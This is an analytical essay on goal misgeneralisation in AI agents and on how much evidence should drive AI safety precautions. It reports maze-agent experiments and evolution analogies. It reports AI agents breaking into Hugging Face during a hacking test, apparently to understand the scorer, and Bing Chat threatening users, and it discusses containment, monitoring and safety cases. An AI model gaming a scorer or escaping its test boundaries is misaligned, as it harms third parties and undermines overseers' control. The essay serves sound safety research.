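Her remaining reason is that a wrong goal is often hard to tell from a lack of skill. She mentions a system that learned to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign that a tumour was malignant. On more varied photographs, such a system just looks bad at diagnosis. She adds that people are unlikely to use a system that fails so visibly. Brown and Young answer this objection best, at least for mazes. They tested whether their agents' choices in new situations were consistent, which they probably would not be if the agents had merely lost their skills.

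Hadshar considered several explanations for the weak evidence. Goal misgeneralisation might need systems that pursue goals more consistently than those of 2023 did, or that reason more abstractly, or it might never affect AI systems to a harmful degree. These explanations have opposite implications for a more capable system, and the record of weaker systems cannot show which is right.

### Predicting preferences from training history

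Brown and Young did not choose their examples to display a failure. Each of their agents moved around an 8 × 8 maze. It earned a point for reaching a goal object, which had a colour (red, blue or black) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring), and lost a tenth of a point for each step that did not reach it. Twelve agents trained on a single goal. The researchers then trained copies of these agents a second time, with a red or black goal, which produced 96 more. Another 190 agents also trained with distractor objects, for a total of 298.

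The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal, and ran each agent through 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

An agent that has only ever looked for red crosses has no obvious reason to prefer a green ring to a black diamond, so the agents might have chosen erratically. To find out, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B was:

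1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Such scores require preferences to be consistent, so an agent that usually prefers A to B and B to C must usually prefer A to C. Scores calculated from three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the agents had fairly stable preferences that no one had trained them to have. But the scores came from watching the same agent make other choices. To predict an agent that nobody has tested, one needs a model that starts from its training. Brown and Young call theirs "latent policy gradients", and it works as follows:

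1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and a 0 for everything else.
2. Represent what the agent has learned by ten hidden numbers, w, which all start at the same value. An object's worth to the agent is v = φ · Sw. The table S describes how easily agents learn about each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another.
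3. Simulate a stage of training. If the goal is the only object, the agent reaches it with probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−v)). Adjust w in 100 small steps to increase p + τh(p). The term h(p) is largest when p is one half, so a larger τ makes the simulated agent less reliable.
4. If there is a second stage, begin it with the w that the first stage produced.
5. Predict the agent's choice between objects a and b. The probability that it goes to a is e^(v_a) ÷ (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 allows for it reaching neither.

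The researchers chose S, τ and the starting value of w to make these predictions match the choices of many agents. They used the same 57 numbers for every agent, whereas each agent's own network had 4.8 million.

A small example shows why the order of training can matter. In the model, training without a distractor stops changing w once the goal is worth 1/τ. Suppose 1/τ is 1, w starts at zero, and agents learn each feature separately and equally easily. An agent that trains only on red crosses ends up valuing "red" and "cross" at 0.5 each.

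Now take an agent that trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses. After the first stage, it values "red" at 0.5 and "diamond" at 0.5. A red cross is already worth 0.5 to it, so the second stage has to add only another 0.5, which it divides equally between the two features. The agent ends up with:

red = 0.75, cross = 0.25, diamond = 0.5

It reaches red crosses as reliably as the other agent. But it would tend to choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, although crosses were its most recent goal.

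The real agents showed the same general effects. One trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more strongly than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Another, trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses, kept a strong preference for things that were blue or diamond-shaped. Someone who looked only at the last stage of training would not have expected this.

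To test the model on unfamiliar kinds of training, the researchers fitted its 57 parameters using only agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict agents with two. They also fitted it to agents without distractors and predicted agents with them. The table gives the average prediction error in each case, measured by KL divergence, where zero is a perfect prediction.

| Method | All agents | One stage to two stages | No distractors to distractors |
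|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Gives every outcome an equal chance | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The model cut the error by about half for two-stage training, and by rather more for distractors, compared with giving every outcome an equal chance. This is the strongest evidence so far that failures and successes in some systems can support detailed predictions about others with a different training history. The earlier stages clearly mattered, since a model that used only the last one did much worse, but their order mattered less. Watching an agent was still a better guide than knowing its history, as scores that the researchers worked out separately from each agent's choices had an error of only 0.092.

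Brown and Young acknowledge that they used one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of task, with no more than two stages of training. They also trained each agent only once, from a single random starting point (a "seed"). They argue that the many similar training sequences partly make up for this. But without repeated runs, we cannot tell how much two agents with identical training would differ, which is the most basic thing to know about a reference class.

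The model also works only for features that researchers have tested. It can make predictions about green objects because the researchers had watched agents respond to them. It has no number for a colour or shape that no agent has met in a test, so it cannot predict how agents will respond to one.

Even small changes can defeat a simple generalisation, such as that agents in mazes favour colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues' agent fitted that pattern when it chose the yellow gem over the red line. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more, although both groups used the same learning algorithm. There were exceptions, such as the agent that trained on red diamonds and strongly preferred red things to diamonds. The result depends on the particular colours and shapes, which a loose comparison leaves out.

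The study can't provide a rate of goal misgeneralisation either. Any one object appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs. If an agent has trained only on red crosses and a maze contains a black plus and a green ring, there is no correct choice for it to miss. Brown and Young measured how agents extend their goals, but deciding which extensions are wrong requires a separate judgement.

### Whether human evolution belongs in the class

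People who cite human evolution as a warning about AI put natural selection and AI training in the same reference class. Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the essay against counting arguments, denies that they belong together. He thinks r in the formula is practically zero.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope points out that natural selection shapes the genes that build a brain, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Nearly all of that learning used to disappear when the animal died. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, keeping even a small part of it transformed their abilities. Pope estimates that if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

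He argues that AI developers do nothing like this. They put most of their computing power into training one large model and do not run billions of learning steps only to delete the result. The sudden growth of human abilities therefore had a cause that AI training lacks.

Pope makes a similar argument about goals. He rejects the analogy between evolution training humans on the savannah before releasing them into the modern world and researchers training an agent before moving the coin. Every human brain starts learning afresh, he argues, so ancient and modern people are separate training runs in different environments. Differences between them therefore do not show how a trained system behaves when its environment changes. Selection also never rewarded a brain directly for fitness during its lifetime. It built in other signals, such as pleasure, and left the brain to learn from those. Pope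 accepts that human values are almost totally misaligned with genetic fitness, which Cannell denies, but he thinks this two-level arrangement explains the misalignment.

He uses an imagined car company to show why others can learn nothing from a failure with a known and avoidable cause. The company is run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but no other manufacturer needs to worry that cars in general tend to explode.

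The argument about separate training runs works well for people who grew up with modern technology, but less well for someone who was already 30 when the contraceptive pill arrived, because that person met a new situation with much the same desires as before. Pope would answer that people keep learning all their lives, which is true, but they do not usually learn to want more descendants.

One can also treat the genes, rather than the brain, as what evolution trained. Byrnes suggests this in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, where he describes a genome as a policy that unfolds into a brain and body. On this view, the genome was selected in one environment and now operates in another. But the comparison then holds only very loosely, since no AI system spends 20 years building and teaching a second learner every time someone uses it.

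Pope shows that evolution is a poor basis for estimating how badly AI training will go. His stronger conclusion, that it provides no evidence, would follow only if the two-level arrangement fully explained human proxy goals. Langosco and colleagues offer another explanation, that complex environments contain many proxies that are easier to learn than the real objective. They give the human liking for rich food as an example, and their own agents learned proxies from direct rewards, without a second level. If human proxy goals arose partly in this way, evolution and AI training have something relevant in common. Even then, the experiments with agents are better evidence for this mechanism than human evolution is.

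Cannell keeps evolution in the reference class, but he thinks natural selection corresponds to the development of technology, and learning in a single brain corresponds to training a single AI system. Good ideas in AI research spread as successful genes do. For example, the transformer, the network design behind most language models, was soon widely used. The people who select among these ideas have values that come from thousands of years of cultural evolution. On this view, many individual AI systems could have somewhat wrong goals while technology as a whole continued to serve humanity, just as many people leave no descendants while the species grows.

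One commenter replied that natural selection favours fitness automatically, because organisms that leave more offspring come to outnumber the rest, but that nothing similar makes technology serve human ethics. Cannell answered that ideas also compete and spread, so a similar pressure applies to AI. But this pressure favours whatever people buy and copy, which is often good for them but can also harm them. Cigarettes, for example, spread around the world. Cannell's optimism and the pessimists' warning both assume that AI development resembles evolution, and Pope's objections to careless comparisons with evolution apply to both.

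Byrnes takes an intermediate position by separating claims of different strength. Evolution shows that when a learning process rewards X, the result will not necessarily want X explicitly, since most people have never heard of inclusive genetic fitness. It also shows that the result could want X, since in such a large population someone almost certainly does. Byrnes thought Soares might put the probability that an advanced AI would fail catastrophically at X, if nobody took special care to prevent it, at upwards of 90%. Byrnes himself would not give a general figure without knowing the learning algorithm, but suggested perhaps 50% for the kind he expected.

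Byrnes does not think evolution helps with that figure, because it is too unlike the training he expects. Machine learning typically updates a model every second or faster, while evolution makes one small change every 20 years or so. He finds the human example useful mainly against someone who thinks a trained system can't end up with a goal other than its reward. CoinRun could serve the same purpose, but such a person might object that the agent was too stupid to understand the reward, which can't be said of humans.

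This is the most defensible of the three positions. Even one unusual case can refute the claim that something is impossible, but it cannot show how often that thing happens. Evolution can therefore make it reasonable to take wrong goals in AI systems seriously, while any estimate of how common they are has to come from systems that developers train in similar ways.

### Whether a failure reveals a goal

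A reference class of systems with wrong goals should contain only systems that had them, and it is often unclear whether a system did. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than steal the answers.

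That describes an immediate aim. It leaves open why the agents wanted to understand the scorer, and at least four explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Why the agents would study the scorer | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned proxy goal | Finding out how scorers work paid off in training, and they now pursue it for its own sake | Make the knowledge useless for getting a better score |
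| Reward seeking | They want a high score and expect the knowledge to help | Convince them that nobody will score the run |
| Instruction following | They took an instruction to do well in the test too literally | Ask for an honest attempt, whatever the score |
| Faulty test set-up | They mistook an outside system for part of the exercise | Mark clearly which systems belong to the exercise |

These explanations can overlap. An agent might want a high score and also be confused about the limits of the exercise. If agents can communicate, some may join an attack because others have started it, so the number who take part is a poor measure of how many initially had the same goal.

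Whether reward seeking counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on what "intended goal" means. An agent that pursues its score has not misgeneralised if the intended goal is whatever training rewarded. But its designers presumably wanted it to be good at the task and to respect other people's computers, and by that standard it has the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues' agent, which followed a bad partner round the coloured spheres, is an easier case. It could observe that it was losing points and had the skills to try another order, but it kept following the partner. This counts strongly against reward seeking, though not against a simple habit of following.

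Shah and colleagues' example of InstructGPT, an early language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, is much less clear. When asked how to steal from a grocery shop, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned to be informative in all circumstances, because its training contained few harmful questions. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, which would be a fault in the feedback rather than goal misgeneralisation. One of the people who built InstructGPT guessed that the ratings for such answers were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues left the question open. It is also unclear whether research on emergent misalignment shows goal misgeneralisation, since the harmful behaviour it finds need not serve any particular goal.

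The Hugging Face attack affected a real company, so it partly answers Hadshar's complaint that examples came only from harmless demonstrations. But we cannot count it as an example of goal misgeneralisation without assuming that the first or perhaps the second explanation in the table is correct.

An agent's attempt to break out of a test can support predictions about other agents, even if the reason for it is unknown. If similar agents take a similar test with the same weak barriers, their developers should expect another attempt. The reason matters once conditions change, because clearer boundaries should stop agents that were confused about the exercise but might do little to stop agents that pursue a high score and have found a way to get it.

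## How much evidence is needed to assert a claim and to act on it

OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack without first settling why its agents had carried it out. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". It also had early signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. A pause like this can make sense even if the developer doubts that its system has a wrong goal.

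How much evidence someone needs depends on whether they want to take a possibility seriously, believe it, or pay for a precaution against it.

Taking a possibility seriously means spending some effort to find out whether it is true. That effort is justified if someone can name a proxy goal, an environment where it would show, and some reason to think training could produce it. Requiring a past failure as well would be unreasonable, because nobody would look for a problem until it had already done harm.

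Believing a claim requires more evidence than testing it does, and it is often fair to ask for historical evidence, especially for claims about how often a kind of training produces proxy goals or how complete the failure will be. Hadshar judged the evidence weak, which is a good reason not to hold such beliefs firmly, but not a reason to skip a test that takes little effort. Asking for historical evidence is less fair when the claim is only that one system has a proxy goal, because a test or an examination of its internals may reveal that goal.

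Paying for a precaution can require less or more evidence than believing that the harm will happen. People insure their houses against fire without believing that the houses will burn down. But a town that is 60% sure of a flood should not spend $80 million to prevent $100 million of damage, if money is all that is at stake.

Cannell's rule that only historical evidence counts is a fair reply to predictions of near-total failure, but a poor one to someone who wants to spend an afternoon on an experiment that moves coins.

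### When a precaution pays for itself

Suppose that a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the cost is C for certain. The precaution therefore pays when:

p > C/L

If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 2%. At a probability of 3%, the expected loss is 1.5, which exceeds C, so the precaution is worth taking. At 1%, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than C, so the precaution is not worth taking.

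The p in this rule is the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability that the system has a wrong goal. A system with a proxy goal also has to meet an environment where the proxy matters, and its behaviour there has to cause the loss. If the chances of these three things are 30%, 50% and 20%, each given the ones before it, then:

p = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03

The precaution is worth taking, although the system probably has the right goal and would probably do no harm even with a proxy goal. Passing the distinguishing test from the earlier example would lower the probability of a proxy goal from 30% to about 2.2%. The probability of the loss would then fall to about 0.2%, and the precaution would no longer be worth taking.

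Most precautions are only partly effective. If a precaution removes a share e of the risk, it pays when:

p > C/(eL)

With the same cost and loss, a precaution that removes a quarter of the risk is worth taking only if the probability is above 8%. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, for example, adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security. If that computing costs $100 million without monitoring, the monitoring adds $20 million. If monitoring also halves the chance of an incident costing $2 billion, the threshold is 20/(0.5 × 2,000), or 2%.

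A precaution can also backfire, for instance if a strict rule in one country moves development to a less careful one. If the precaution raises the risk overall, e is negative and no probability of loss is high enough to justify it.

### When nobody can defend the number

Applying the rule requires a value for p, and estimates for the most serious losses differ enormously. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median among "superforecasters", people with training and a good record in forecasting, was 0.38%. With a threshold of 2%, only the AI experts' figure would justify the precaution. A weighted average of the two would exceed 2% only if the AI experts received more than about 62% of the weight.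 These estimates are old, but newer ones would have the same problem if people reached them in the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use the tournament to argue that governments should disregard such figures. They see three ways to justify a probability. One is to count similar past events, but they think nothing resembles human extinction through AI closely enough. Another is to calculate it from a theory, but nobody has a reliable theory of how technology and its regulation will develop. The third is personal judgement, and they found the forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

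They also argue that a forecaster's past success would not help, because she could exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from her scores. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1%. It would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

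This objection is strong against putting estimates of extinction into the rule, but weaker against estimating how often training produces proxy goals. Researchers can train more agents and count how many learn proxy goals, and Brown and Young could check their predictions about agents' preferences against what the agents did. The last of the three probabilities in the chain usually has the least support when the loss is a catastrophe.

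Uncertainty about p does not by itself change the decision. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the average is 3% and the precaution is still worth taking. The decision is harder when nobody can defend the average either. Even then, a precaution with a low enough cost may avoid the dispute. If it costs 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to 0.2%, below both of the tournament's medians.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) also encourages policymakers to consider setting probabilities aside. An old method from decision theory is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If a fully effective precaution costs 1 and the loss it prevents is 50, taking it needlessly has a regret of 1, while skipping it and suffering the loss has a regret of 49, so the method recommends the precaution. But it would recommend any fully effective precaution that costs less than half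 of the loss, however unlikely the loss is. It is therefore sensible to use only after excluding fanciful losses on other grounds.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma" when governments face it. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that may be hard to undo, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

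Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they give reasons to think that waiting is risky. AI systems improve month to month, while major laws usually take years. Developers keep much of what they know about their systems private. Tests before release often fail to predict behaviour afterwards, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested. Good evidence of wrong goals in particular could therefore arrive late or never.

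In an "if-then" commitment, a developer decides in advance which findings will trigger which safeguards. Such commitments suit claims about goals well, because people who disagree about how likely an agent is to have a proxy goal can still agree beforehand on what it would have to do in a test to show that it has one.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue for early action. They think existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure, that have happened before, or that companies are willing to discuss. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes.

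They also mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. This is a good example for claims about goals because, despite the shuttle's excellent record, there was already historical evidence of the mechanism that would cause the disaster. Engineers had found damaged rubber seals in the boosters after earlier flights and had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather.

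Casper and colleagues' comparison with the tobacco industry is less helpful. The industry's defenders were still asking for more evidence in 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. They were rejecting existing evidence, whereas the dispute over AI is partly about what to do without evidence. Casper and colleagues also choose cases in which the people who wanted to wait were wrong, so their examples cannot show how often early action is wasted.

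Casper and colleagues' case depends more on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced systems with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

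The earlier numbers illustrate how much such evidence can be worth. Without a test, the best choice was to take the precaution, for a loss of 1. Suppose someone tests the system first and takes the precaution only if it fails. It will fail 32% of the time, so the precaution adds an expected loss of 0.32. A system with the proxy goal will sometimes pass, which adds another 0.075. The total is about 0.4, so the test is worth running if it adds a loss of less than about 0.6 and nothing goes wrong in the meantime, even if nobody has yet seen the system fail.

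Process rules are also a burden, and paperwork that nobody examines produces no evidence. Casper and colleagues reply that such rules are much less burdensome than a ban, and that the largest developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. Their reply is convincing for registration and incident reports, but a thorough outside assessment could cost a small company a good deal more.

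Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to using extinction estimates to justify restricting AI development. They say that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A duty to report incidents would seem to qualify. Narayanan and 16 others also wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). Casper and colleagues criticise that article as vague, but it calls for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal". Both men later contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser, though its contributors did not agree on everything.

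Disagreement remains about measures with serious drawbacks, such as restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they left the argument for a later essay. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader has a point, because in terms of the rule, Narayanan and Kapoor are claiming that e is negative, and that claim needs evidence as much as a claim about p does.

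### Who has to show what

Often neither the critics nor the developer can produce enough evidence, and then the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If the critics have it, the developer may go ahead unless someone shows that the system has a wrong goal. If the developer has it, the developer must wait until it has shown that the system is safe enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions take away people's freedom. This is a reasonable starting point for governments, but it works badly when the critic cannot examine the system. The developer has the training data, the internal test results and the model, while much of the harm from a failure could fall on other people. However, no developer can prove that a system has no wrong goal, because some proxy goal will always fit every test result so far.

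With current methods, putting the burden of proof on either critics or developers can go badly wrong. Suppose that 30 out of 100 systems have a hidden wrong goal, and that auditors find 58% of these (the best rate in AuditBench) and never flag a harmless system. If critics have the burden, the auditors stop about 17 of the bad systems and the other 13 go ahead. If developers must instead show that the probability of a hidden goal is below 2%, one clean audit isn't enough, because it leaves the probability at about 15%. All 100 systems then have to wait, including the 70 harmless ones. Four clean audits would reduce the probability to about 1.3%, but only if each had an independent chance of finding the goal, and auditors with the same tools might all miss the same thing.

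Safety cases partly address this problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Dangerous industries have long used safety cases, which place the burden of proof on the developer. The developer can argue that the system would do little harm even with a wrong goal, because it cannot reach anything important or because someone would notice and stop it in time, and so doesn't have to prove that the goal is right.

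In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

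The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, attack their own containment to find gaps, and keep records that an agent cannot alter. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not a model's later use, when a distribution shift may be greatest.

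OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also says that the company could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during the research stage, so it relied heavily on containment. This is sensible, because it is easier to test whether an agent can reach the internet than to find out what it is aiming for. But containment can fail, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack showed that it should not rely on containment alone.

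Someone also has to judge whether the burden of proof has been met. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, with any of them able to veto the training run. Some of these managers would also be held accountable for the run's safety in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes make it harder for a weak argument to be accepted, but all the reviewers would work for the company that wants the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a huge improvement on current practice.

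InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a broader rule, under which companies would demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The leaders did not say who would enforce this or what part governments would play.

No one has settled how strong a safety case must be, either. The AI company Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible and would ideally like an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The reviewers could compare such a limit directly with C/L. But Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, so for now the reviewers have to use their judgement.

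The burden of proof can also shift as evidence comes in. Once a critic has given enough reason to take a particular proxy goal seriously, the developer should have to test for it or give a good reason for refusing, because the developer can run the test far more easily than the critic can. If a failure could do great and irreversible harm to other people, the developer should bear the burden from the start.

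### Very large imagined losses

As L grows, the threshold C/L approaches zero. If C is 1 and L is a billion, any probability above one in a billion is enough. But nobody can tell whether a vague fear has a probability of one in a billion or one in a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs whatever one gives up by believing.

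People who oppose a precaution can also appeal to tiny probabilities of huge losses. Suppose a critic claims a new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of a billion, for an expected loss of 1,000. Someone else replies that stopping the system has a two-in-a-million chance of preventing a discovery that would have averted an equally large loss, for an expected loss of 2,000. If neither can defend their probability, the decision depends on who made up the larger one.

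The size of an imagined loss should not count until the critic has given evidence for the steps that would lead to it. The critic needs to say which proxy goal the system may have and why training would produce it. The proxy goal must matter in a relevant environment, and there must be a plausible route from the system's behaviour there to a loss of that size. Experiments on similar systems or findings about the system's internals can support some of these steps.

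The probability also has to come from a method that could have given a lower answer if the tests had gone differently. The critic needs some reason to think the precaution would remove more risk than it adds.

People can estimate the risk of a loss that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can do this for a catastrophic asteroid strike, though nobody has recorded one. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests, together with some physics, show how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture.

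Researchers have observed small failures from goal misgeneralisation, such as agents that run past coins or hoard keys. They cannot yet calculate from these how often a more capable system would pursue a wrong goal, or how much damage it would do. Without that calculation, the small failures can justify tests, monitoring and perhaps a pause of a few weeks, but not a permanent halt to AI development.
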